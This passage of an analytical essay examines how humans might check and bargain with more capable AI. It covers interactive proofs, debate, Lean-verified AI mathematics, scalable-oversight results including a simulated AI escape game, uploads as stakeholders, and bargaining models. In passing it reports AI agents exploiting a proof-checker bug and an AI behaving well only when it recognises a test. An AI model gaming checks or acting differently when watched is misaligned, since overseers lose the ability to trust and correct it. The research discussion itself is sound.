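The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 9, so the true sum is 14. Anyone can add four numbers, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. The verifier can check the claim without adding up the cases:

1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) with x left open. The prover answers 8x + 3. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 3 and 11, which add up to 14, as claimed.
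2. The verifier picks a random x, say 20. The prover's formula gives 8 × 20 + 3 = 163, so g(20, 0) + g(20, 1) should be 163.
3. The verifier asks for g(20, y) with y left open. The prover answers 83y + 40. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 40 and 123, which add up to 163.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 621. The verifier works out g(20, 7) directly, gets 40 + 21 + 560 = 621, and accepts the claim.

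A prover who claimed that the sum was 15 could not start by answering 8x + 3, because that formula gives a different total. He might answer 9x + 3 instead. The graphs of the two formulas are straight lines that cross at only one point. At x = 20, the false formula gives 183 instead of 163, so he has to defend 183 with another false formula. In the last step, the verifier does its own calculation and catches him unless a random choice landed on a crossing point. If the verifier picks from 101 numbers each time, the prover's chance of escape is at most about 2%, and the verifier can make that chance as small as it likes by picking from more numbers. With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 short rounds instead of 10^30 additions.

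Logical statements can be turned into formulas of this kind by writing true as 1, false as 0 and "and" as multiplication. The sum then counts the cases in which a statement holds. A prover can therefore show that no such case exists by showing that the count is zero, even when nobody knows a short certificate for that claim. Shamir extended the method to statements of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move...", which mean that a player can force a win.

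### Debate before a weak judge

Sum-check requires an exact formula, because the verifier evaluates it at values such as x = 20 that stand for neither true nor false. Nobody can write one for a question like whether a treaty is fair. In the 2018 paper AI Safety via Debate, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that can use ordinary human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides who won, and each system is rewarded only for winning.

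Debate saves the judge work because she follows a single line of argument. If a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. At each level, the opponent picks the claim he thinks is weakest, so after six choices the judge has to assess only one small claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, whereas with one adviser and no questioning she could settle only problems in NP.

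"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits by revealing six pixels between them, the program's accuracy rose to 88.9%. The judge was a program and the question had a definite answer, so the result is weak evidence about debates over treaties.

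The theory assumes that the judge assesses the last small claim correctly, that the debaters do not conspire against her, and that refuting a lie is easier than making it convincing. It also assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computation, though finding the right reply could take exponentially many steps.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed the problem of unlimited computing in their 2023 paper on doubly efficient debate. The honest debater writes out a calculation or a line of reasoning step by step, the opponent may challenge any step, and the judge checks only the disputed one. The honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of work, even against a liar who does exponentially more. This requires a way to reach the answer in a feasible number of steps, each simple enough for a human to judge. If some steps involve chance, tiny changes in the probabilities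 must also leave the answer unchanged.

A liar can still exploit arguments whose errors are hard to locate. He might split the argument for a false claim into 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, without knowing which one. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is false but can't identify the wrong step. In the prover-estimator debate that the same three researchers proposed in 2025, she instead estimates the probability that each step is right. If she gives every step 99.9% and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which is too low to establish the conclusion. To object, the liar would have to show that her estimates are wrong, but he can't find the error either.

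But the same treatment would defeat a correct argument that needed all 1,000 steps, because the prover would struggle to show that a step deserves 100% instead of 99.9%. The guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that a true answer must have some supporting argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. Long mathematical proofs usually lack this property, and nobody knows how many important practical questions have it.

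### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians can write a long proof in Lean, and a fairly small program then tests whether each step follows from the steps before it. The check requires no mathematical insight, and its result is the same whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. By late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a machine-checked proof and 216 did not.

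For the results without Lean proofs, readers still have to find any errors themselves. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group of mathematicians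 who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

A developer's confidence in a proof is a poor substitute for checking it. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. Experts later judged one of them incorrect, though OpenAI had been confident in it, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. In August OpenAI published ten other results, this time all with formal proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) gives the document's length as 249 pages. A reader who trusts the proof checker Lean can skip the arguments but still has to read the formal statements and the definitions they use.

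Those statements need careful reading because Lean checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement but cannot check whether that statement expresses what people meant. A wrong statement can look right because a familiar formula can have an unfamiliar meaning in Lean. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, since no natural number is negative. The maintainers of Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of unsolved problems written in Lean, ask users to report and correct misstated problems.

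A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI released a written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers thin out. Their proof is written in Lean code, and Alpöge admits he does not yet fully understand it. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct. But according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement expressed the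 real hypothesis. Machine checking can therefore let people know that something is true long before they know why. They can then use the result, but they may need AI systems again to extend or adapt it.

Translating a proof into Lean can be a large part of the work. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long. Once the formal version exists, anyone can rerun the check with much less effort. A weak party can avoid doing the translation itself by considering only proofs that come with a formal version.

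The party also needs a computer it can trust. AI systems might one day design the chips and write the software that run the check, and a flaw in either could make a false proof pass. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, AI agents exploited such a bug in a proof checker. Independent checkers reduce the risk. Anthropic, for instance, described how to check Claude's algebraic proof with a second program called nanoda. But a second checker gives little protection if all the machines came from one supplier.

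### Claims that resist checking

An input on which a computer program fails is a short certificate that the program has a flaw. A claim that the program has no flaw covers every possible input, and a program that reads just 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs. Nobody knows of a short certificate for such claims in general, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. An interactive proof would let the verifier work quickly, but the prover in the sum-check protocol might have to add up all 2 × 10^90 cases, which no civilisation could do.

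A particular program can still come with a proof if its designers build it with one in mind. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. AI systems could greatly reduce that work, and a buyer could then insist on a proof. But the proof would show only that the program meets its specification, which can leave out something the buyer cares about.

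Claims that an answer is the best possible raise the same difficulty. Anyone can add up the length of a delivery route, but proving that no shorter route exists means ruling out all the others. Often a buyer doesn't need that proof. Gwern mentions a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, and a delivery company would lose almost nothing by accepting a route that close to the shortest.

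In games, the best move can depend on everything that might follow. Mathematicians have proved that in generalised chess, which is played on boards of any size, the number of steps needed to work out the winner can grow exponentially with the size of the board. Nobody knows of a short proof that play is perfect, because the proof must cover every possible reply to each move. If an AI system advises a weak player to give up her queen, she can often test the advice only by following it. In theory, a verifier could check claims about generalised chess by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, as detectives question suspects in separate rooms, but the provers might have to do an impossible amount of work.

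Many practical claims have no formal statement, and evidence for them may arrive late. An AI system might predict that a new material will stay safe for 50 years, but accelerated tests help only if the testers know what could go wrong. Rare failures also take many trials to detect. To be 95% confident that failures occur less than once in n trials, an inspector needs about 3n trials without a failure, or about three million for a limit of one in a million. This assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an AI system that recognises a test could behave well only while it is being tested.

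### How often checking is easier

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that people overestimate how often checking is easier than discovering. He thinks the usual intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. As a counterexample, he points out that anyone can quickly write a program that halts, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt. He also notes that people buy refrigerators and keyboards with flaws they never notice, because they do not know what to look for. For the same reason, a non-expert may be unable to tell a real expert from a fraud.

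The halting example is weaker than it looks, because the buyer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. She can ask for a program with a proof that it halts, and reject it if the proof is too hard to follow. A shopper who misses a flaw in a refrigerator would almost certainly build a worse refrigerator herself. Even when checking is hard, the decision to delegate depends on whether checking is easier than doing the job.

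Others can also look for flaws for the checker. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike accepts that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program. But if a second AI system points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it far more easily than find it unaided. Wentworth's critics think this is the case that matters, because people supervising AI would have AI help.

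However, confirming individual bugs never shows that none remain. A seller needs only one place to hide a flaw, so the buyer has to search everywhere. Wentworth adds that knowing of no cases where people failed to confirm a real flaw is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because people would probably not notice them. His argument is most convincing when a seller is trying to deceive and one undetected flaw could be disastrous. It is much less convincing for a Lean proof or a factorisation, because the seller cannot make a wrong one pass the check.

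### Supervision across a wider gap

Checking that relies on judgement becomes less reliable as the capability gap widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to supervise the other. They used the results to estimate how often supervision would succeed if the strongest system were 400 Elo points above the first supervisor in general ability.

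| Game | Estimated success of supervision at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Inspecting computer code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI system to escape | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. They already assume the best available chain of supervisors, in which people or AI systems they trust oversee a slightly stronger system, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every link has to work, so if each of ten links worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 60% of the time. The projected rates come from simple games between models available in 2025, so they are weak evidence about the exact values at technological maturity. The differences between games are more informative, because they suggest that the design of a check can matter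 as much as the size of the capability gap.

A check that uses a certificate does not weaken as the capability gap grows. Multiplying two primes to confirm that they are the factors of a number is no harder when the mind that found them is a billion times more capable than the one checking. Humans far behind AI systems would therefore do best to put as many of their dealings as possible into a form that a simple, trusted program can check. They would depend on judgement for everything else, and that judgement might fail more often the further behind they fell.

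### What a checker can bargain for

The ability to check lets a weaker party refuse bad offers and pay only for work that succeeds, as when a town pays for a bridge only after it passes inspection. This gives humans more leverage from whatever they own, because AI systems have to deliver something that works to get it.

Checking is worth most when suppliers compete. Suppose a cure is worth 1,000 to a community, and two AI suppliers can discover it, one at a cost of 10 and the other at a cost of 12. If the community can test the cure, competition should push the price down to about 12, whereas a single supplier could charge nearly 1,000. If nobody could test the cure, a supplier with a convincing fake could undercut both, and honest suppliers might leave the market. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar effect in the used-car market.

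Competing suppliers can also check one another. The community could pay suppliers for each flaw they find in a competitor's work, since confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. This would fail if the suppliers colluded, or if they were so similar that they missed the same flaws.

But being able to check an answer does not force anyone to supply it or act on it. A supplier may refuse to sell, and humans who had lost their land, computers and money would have nothing to offer it. Refusing a bad offer helps only if they can live without a deal. A landowner who can prove that an intruder's deed to her farm is forged still needs a court to hear the case and someone willing to remove the intruder.

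## Whether humans who reach parity still count as human stakeholders

People with ordinary brains who can check whether their claims are respected, but cannot enforce them, need a capable ally. Enhanced or uploaded people are obvious candidates, since they could enforce those claims if they matched AI systems. This would help humanity only if they still counted as human stakeholders, meaning parties whose interests an arrangement protects because they are human or are the continuation of one.

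Suppose a treaty reserves a tenth of the Sun's energy for humans, and a woman who uploaded herself a century ago claims part of it. Her claim depends on whether she keeps the rights she had before uploading (entitlement). She might keep those rights and still be unable to speak for people who never uploaded (representation), just as a farmer who retires to the city keeps her savings but may become a poor spokeswoman for farmers.

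### Four tests

The treaty could define a human party by biological descent, psychological continuity, continuity of values or recognition by other humans. The table applies these tests to a person who enhances her brain gradually, a person who uploads her mind to a computer through a scan that destroys her brain, and an edited copy of an upload.

| Test | Gradual enhancement | Destructive upload | Copied and edited upload |
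|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | passes while living tissue remains | fails, unless descent includes copying | fails, unless descent includes copying |
| Psychological continuity | passes if each stage keeps most of the last | passes if a computer can continue a person | depends on how much the editor changed |
| Continuity of values | may fail slowly | passes at first | fails if the editor replaced her values |
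| Recognition by humans | likely, since friends know her throughout | depends on local beliefs | doubtful, especially for many copies |

### Biological descent

Descent would usually be easy to check from birth records or a genetic sample. A strict test of biological descent would exclude uploads, which have no living cells. A looser test could admit anything derived from a human, but it would then also admit AI systems trained on human writing.

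*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) tentatively suggests two principles that count against the strict test. Under these principles, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence. An upload who thinks and feels as she did before uploading would therefore matter as much as she did then, but so would an AI system with the same thoughts and feelings and no human past. The treaty would need a reason other than moral status to admit her and exclude the AI system. States already draw a similar distinction when they give their citizens benefits that they deny to equally deserving foreigners.

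Being descended from humans is also a poor guide to whether someone can represent them. Humans descend from fish, but that doesn't qualify them to represent the interests of fish.

### Psychological continuity

In his 1984 book Reasons and Persons, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness or continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity. Connectedness consists of direct psychological connections between a person at one time and at another, such as a memory of an experience, an intention later carried out, or a lasting belief. It is strong if there are at least half as many connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

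Gradual enhancement can preserve continuity while connectedness fades. If a person keeps 98% of her connections from each year to the next, the chain never breaks, but only about 2% of the original connections remain after 200 years. An upload who ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain would experience those 200 years in about ten weeks of calendar time. The treaty would therefore have to specify whether an unbroken chain is enough for someone to still count as a human stakeholder.

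A destructive upload raises a harder problem, because the original brain is gone. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) gives one argument that the upload is the same person and one that it is not. In the second, a scanner copies Dave's brain without harming it, leaving a biological Dave and a digital one. It seems natural to say that the biological Dave is the original and keeps his possessions and friends. If the digital Dave is not Dave in that case, it is hard to see how destroying the biological one could turn him into Dave.

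In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, none of his biological brain remains. No single replacement seems to end his life, so Dave appears to survive all of them. The surgeons could also make the same replacements over hours, minutes or seconds, and the fastest version would hardly differ from replacing the whole brain at once.

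The two arguments cannot both be right. A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages carry identity from one system to the next, as with a ship whose owners replace one plank at a time. An optimist can reply that nondestructive scanning splits Dave into two continuers, each of whom has what matters in survival. Chalmers leans towards optimism. He would hesitate before a destructive upload but is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading.

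Other philosophers are divided on whether a person survives uploading. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation into new matter, and 31% the view that she dies. The 2020 edition asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and about 54% answered that the person dies and 27% that she survives. A treaty that relied on expert opinion might therefore not count uploads as human stakeholders.

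In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is essentially her brain, Merge eventually kills her, however smoothly it works. They also reject the idea that a mind is a program, because a program is as abstract as an equation, while minds exist in time and cause things to happen. A defender of uploading can reply that the upload is a running computer, which also does both.

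Since nobody can settle which theory of the self is right, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They advise people to add to intact brain tissue instead of replacing it, and want regulators to make sellers of enhancements disclose the dispute over identity, as drug companies disclose side effects. People who followed this advice would survive under more theories of the self, but their biological brains would remain the slow part of their enhanced minds.

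In his 2010 book Humanity's End, the philosopher Nicholas Agar treats uploading as a bet. Someone who uploads may lose her life if computers cannot have minds, while someone who refuses can still benefit from medicine that keeps her body healthy. As that medicine improves, she has less reason to take the risk. However, if only uploads can match AI systems, refusing would also mean giving up parity.

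An upload would also have to be conscious to count as a human stakeholder, since one that feels nothing might have no interests to protect. Chalmers argues that gradually replacing the parts of a brain would preserve consciousness if each new part did exactly what the old one did. Otherwise, consciousness would have to vanish when one tiny part changed, or fade while the person sincerely reported that nothing had happened, and he finds both unlikely.

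Schneider proposed a test in which surgeons replace brain tissue with chips and ask patients whether any part of their experience is missing. The test could reveal a faulty chip. But if a chip reproduced the old tissue's effects perfectly, the patient would give the same answers whether or not her experience had changed.

### Continuity of values

A person can survive a change and still stop wanting what she used to want. Agar objects to radical enhancement, which he defines as raising abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans, mainly because he thinks it would cut people off from experiences and relationships that humans rightly value. For example, someone who could read all the world's novels in an afternoon might no longer care about her book club.

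Ordinary lives contain such changes too, and few adults regret that they stopped caring about sandcastles. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives even a complete overhaul of her mind if it happens one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. If he is right, a radically enhanced person could keep her entitlement under the treaty after losing the values that made her a good representative.

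Suppose an employer uploads a copy of an accountant's mind and edits the copy to care only about the firm's profits. The copy remembers the accountant's childhood and recognises her sister, so it might pass a test of memory. But giving it the accountant's vote would in effect give the employer a second vote.

Human values alone would not be enough to identify a human party to the treaty, because an AI system could share them without being the continuation of any human. Such a system might even represent ordinary people better than a radically enhanced person would. Whether an enhanced person may represent others could depend on whether they would choose her to speak for them. Her own entitlements under the treaty could depend instead on whether the original person freely agreed to the changes. That consent would have to come before the changes, since whoever edits a mind can make it approve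 of the edit.

### Recognition by other humans

In practice, human communities might decide who counts. Chalmers expects that most people would come to accept gradually uploaded friends and relatives who behaved normally, and that the idea that uploading had killed them would seem faintly ridiculous. This acceptance would be weak evidence that they had survived, though, since a good imitation would also behave normally.

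Letting relationships count has some philosophical support. Bostrom and Shulman cite the philosopher Mary Ann Warren's view that a being's relationships can raise its moral status above the level its own capacities would justify, as with babies and pets. On this view, an upload who was still somebody's mother would have a claim that a newly made AI system lacked. But AI systems can form relationships too. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that people may have closer social ties to AI assistants and advisers than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

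Recognition is also easy to manipulate or withhold. AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans in conversation, so a capable mind could probably win acceptance without deserving it. Majorities have denied other human groups equal standing throughout history, and an unpopular upload could lose her rights because her neighbours found her strange.

### A millionth of the computation

Many enhanced people might keep their brains and add hardware. Suppose a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second joins hardware that performs 10^21. The brain's share of the total is

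10^15 ÷ (10^15 + 10^21) ≈ 0.000001

or about a millionth. The share supports Shulman's prediction that such combinations would become "basically AI systems", since this hybrid would lose almost no capability if the brain stopped contributing to the work.

The brain's share of a hybrid's computation is less informative about who the hybrid is. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. A large part of a mind's computation can therefore have little to do with what makes someone a person. On the view that a person is her brain, the brain is still the whole person even if it does only a millionth of the hybrid's computation, and the rest of the hybrid is equipment.

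Control matters more for representation. In *We have to Upgrade*, McCaleb hopes that people could become "something like the amygdala" of a larger mind. The amygdala is a small brain region that helps produce fear and other emotions, and it can redirect everything else a person is doing. A brain could likewise set the goals while hardware worked out how to achieve them.

But human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits a second, so the hardware would perform about 10^20 operations for each of those bits. It would prepare the options, predict the consequences and select which questions to raise. The person could have final say over every decision and still be unable to judge any of them.

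Researchers could measure the brain's influence by connecting copies of the same hardware to different people and giving each hybrid the same decisions. If the hybrids chose differently in ways that reflected each person's values, the brains would be in control to some extent. If they all chose alike, the brains would have little influence. The result could change over time, as the hardware accumulated memories and habits of its own. After 50 years, losing the brain might matter to the hybrid no more than losing an eye, and the treaty would have to specify whether what remained was still human.

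### Whether enhanced people would outrank ordinary ones

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Most people think humans have more of it than mice, often citing human reasoning and self-awareness. Enhanced people would have more of both, which suggests they might outrank ordinary humans as humans outrank mice. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised this possibility in a 2009 article on cognitive disability and enhancement.

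Allen Buchanan replied in the same year that the status of persons probably depends on a threshold. On this view, anyone who can act on moral reasons and answer for their conduct has full status, and being better at either adds nothing. It is hard to explain why the highest threshold should lie just below ordinary human ability, since a less capable species might have placed it just below its own.

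Thomas Douglas argued in 2013 that Buchanan's reply fails, and offered a different one. He argued that even if enhancement made it permissible to harm ordinary people in more situations, the enhanced would gain protection, so the overall distribution of protection need not become worse. This answers an objection to enhancement in general, but ordinary people would still have lost some of their protection.

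An upload could have stronger claims to resources without having a higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human can. They suggest that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year. That energy would provide 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life, so a hospital trying to save as many months of life as possible would favour the digital minds.

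*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that the paper conflates two ways humans could lose out. One digital mind might have a stronger claim than one human, or a great many digital minds with ordinary claims might together outweigh humans. Equal moral status would not rule out either possibility, and a limit on copying would help only with the second.

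Shulman and Bostrom report that Agar sees the prospect of such claims as a reason not to create posthumans. Others accept the existence of posthumans but limit what humans owe them. Many moral theories do not require people to give away what they own to whoever would benefit most, and many allow people to favour their family or community. Shulman and Bostrom warn that defenders of racial hierarchy have used similar reasoning, and that favouring biological humans over emulations would be especially hard to justify because the two have such similar minds.

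### Copies and votes

Equal status for uploads would cause trouble at elections, because uploads could copy themselves. If an upload copied herself and every copy did the same, there would be more than ten million of her after 24 rounds. With one vote each, they could outvote everyone else in a country of ten million voters. Ten million emulations would need about 200 megawatts if they ran as efficiently as brains, which is within the capacity of a large data centre.

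Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. In their earlier paper, they suggest that anyone who copies herself might have to share her voting power with the copies, so that ten million copies would have one vote between them. They argue that humans would accept such a rule if they could duplicate themselves, so it need not discriminate against digital minds.

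Vote-sharing works best while the copies are nearly identical. After 20 years of separate lives, two copies might disagree about everything and have no more in common than sisters, so each would seem to deserve her own vote. But if every copy gained a full vote after 18 years, as children do, a politician could make a million copies and wait for them to qualify. If the waiting period counted the years a copy had experienced, a copy running 1,000 times as fast as a brain would qualify in less than a week.

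Limiting new copies avoids this. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits, which could cap the number of voters, and bonds, which would require anyone who creates a mind to first set aside enough money to support it. Bonds would protect the welfare system, but a rich person could still buy an election by posting enough of them. Enforcing either rule would require inspecting private computers, since a hidden copy needs only electricity and a processor. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies. This would reduce the incentive to make them but would also penalise minds that had no say in their own creation.

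*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, because it adapts human rights to a world where the basic categories behind those rights may no longer apply. Counting voters, for example, works because each human body holds one mind, which nobody can duplicate or merge with another. If uploads could split in the morning and combine their memories at night, the number of voters would depend on the time of the count.

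Property raises the same question, though it would be easier to settle in the treaty. If an upload and all her copies jointly owned one share of energy, making more copies would not enlarge it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies could hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, including intellectual property and reputation.

### A new gap among humans

If only some humans upgrade, the old gap reappears between upgraded and ordinary humans. Suppose ordinary humans score 10 on a capability scale, AI systems score 100, and 1% of humans upgrade to 100. The upgraded humans have reached parity with AI, but the average human score has risen only from 10 to 10.9.

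Turner and Schneider warn that enhancement could open an intellectual gap between rich and poor if only the wealthy could afford it. Subsidies would help with the cost, but they wouldn't help people who refuse enhancement on principle or believe that uploading would kill them. That group could be large, since philosophers are divided over whether a person would survive uploading.

Upgraded people might be allies for everyone else. They could check an AI system's work, negotiate at its speed and explain the results to relatives they still loved. But their material interests would change. An upload needs electricity and processors but not farmland or breathable air, so in a dispute over whether to cover fields with solar panels, her interests might be closer to an AI system's than to her brother's.

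Differences in thinking speed would strain the relationship further. To an upload who thought 1,000 times as fast as a brain, a one-week public consultation would feel like about 19 years. She might reasonably complain about waiting for ordinary voters on every decision, and they might reasonably object that she had decided everything before they had time to respond. If the treaty treated humans as a single party, upgraded people would probably do most of the negotiating and could direct most of the human share to themselves. Giving people with unaltered brains separate seats and a separate share would reduce that risk.

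### Competition and the loss of human traits

Even if everyone upgraded, competition could change who they were. In his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom imagines uploads that compete for work and copy themselves when they succeed. Humour, love, play and art may have helped our ancestors survive, but they might not help an upload compete for work. Uploads could also replace parts of their own minds with specialised modules bought from others. Bostrom worries that this could end in a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious.

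This could happen without anyone changing her mind. Suppose that 99% of uploads love music, that this makes them 5% less productive, and that in each round of copying, uploads get places in proportion to their productivity. Music lovers would be a minority after 90 rounds, or seven and a half years if each round took a month. Each surviving upload could still pass a test of psychological continuity, because she would have an unbroken chain of memories back to a human. But as a group, the survivors would no longer represent the people who first uploaded.

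Shulman and Bostrom write that economic competition could also push computer owners to delete "obsolete" digital minds often, because an owner can immediately replace a deleted mind with a fully trained copy of the newest edition. An upload who declined an edit that made her rivals more productive might then lose both her job and the hardware she ran on.

Some human traits would probably survive because they give a competitive advantage. Trustworthiness attracts partners, and curiosity leads to useful discoveries, at least until technological maturity leaves little to discover. To preserve the rest, Bostrom proposes global coordination strong enough to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing the most ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidising those that keep the traits people value. A guaranteed share of energy would also help, since an upload could then keep her love of music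 even if it made her less productive.

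## What each outcome would mean for the stability of shared arrangements

A guaranteed share of energy would protect uploaded people only as long as someone had a reason to honour it. The same is true of any law, property right or treaty between humans and AI systems. A stronger party may honour these arrangements because it needs the weaker party, because breaking them would harm its own interests, or because it cares what happens to the weaker party. The first two reasons rely on the weaker party's leverage, which can differ depending on whether the capability gap freezes, widens or closes.

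### Creatures of inferior strength

The philosopher David Hume described the problem in *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. Hume thought people should treat these creatures gently out of compassion but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures could own nothing that people had to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

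Hume thought that rules of justice exist because they are useful when goods are scarce and selfish people can all gain from restraint. Nobody would need them if everyone had more than enough or cared about others as much as about themselves. A side that is overwhelmingly stronger gains nothing by restraining itself. Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume limits true society to rough equals, whose interests help to determine the conventions behind justice.

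Hume thought that justice does not constrain the strong in their treatment of creatures too weak to resist or to make their resentment felt, and he believed that humans stand in this position towards animals. He also wrote that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over Native Americans, had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. Men acting together were strong enough to deny women property, he thought, but women could usually break up the alliance by winning men over. Humans might likewise gain some protection if AI systems had different interests and competed for human support.

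Contractarians, who base justice on agreement, face the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gauthier argued in 1986 that rational people must keep their agreements where agreement is possible and beneficial. His argument would not apply to an AI system that gained nothing from dealing with humans.

*Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf, 2011) addresses the objection that theories based on mutual advantage deny justice to the people who most need it. Vanderschraaf's later book *Strategic Justice*, which Sugden (2021) discusses in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, presents a model in which people help those who cannot contribute. This practice can enforce itself if anyone who refuses to help loses everyone else's cooperation. AI systems could sustain a similar practice towards humans, because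 each would still need to cooperate with other AI systems.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts that such a model proves protection is possible, but concedes that mutual advantage cannot guarantee it. The strong could equally well settle on a practice that excludes the weak. Some critics also insist that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in every situation, which no mutual-advantage theory provides.

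### A bargaining model

Many people hope that humans and AI systems will stay on good terms because each will need the other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, tests this hope with a model in which the human population and the AI population divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and AI gets the rest. The outcome depends mainly on four things:

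- **Independence:** the fraction of its productivity that AI keeps without human labour, institutions and infrastructure.
- **Cost of conflict:** what each side loses if bargaining fails.
- **Bargaining power:** other advantages, such as patience, speed and the ability to commit.
- **Alignment:** the weight α that AI gives to human welfare when it chooses, compared with 1 - α for its own goal.

Mohseni makes no claim about what AI systems feel. The model requires only that they act as if they had goals. It measures human welfare as

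human payoff = 1 - e^(-s × x)

Here s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold all the resources (x = 1) and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 - e^(-1), or about 0.632. Once AI raises s, humans need only a 1/s share of resources to be as well off as before. If s is 100, they need 1%.

Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would have if the talks failed, and for humans that may be below this baseline. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 100 a week and a gang can do 60 worth of damage. She will accept any deal that leaves her more than 40. If she pays the gang 50, both sides are better off than if they had fought, but she has half of what she earned before the gang arrived.

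Without any alignment, AI gives humans resources only to keep them productive. Both sides can then do better than they would alone only if

share humans need < 1 - independence

If s is 3, humans need a third of the resources. An AI population with an independence of 0.5 would lose half its output without humans, so it can give up a third and still be better off. At 0.8 it would give up at most a fifth, which is less than humans need. If s is 100, exchange can work until independence reaches 0.99. The share needed to support human workers and institutions must also be small enough for the condition to hold.

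This condition does not include capability. If AI becomes a thousand times as productive, it gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it could also produce a thousand times as much without that help. Humans keep their leverage as long as AI remains dependent on them, however wide the capability gap becomes.

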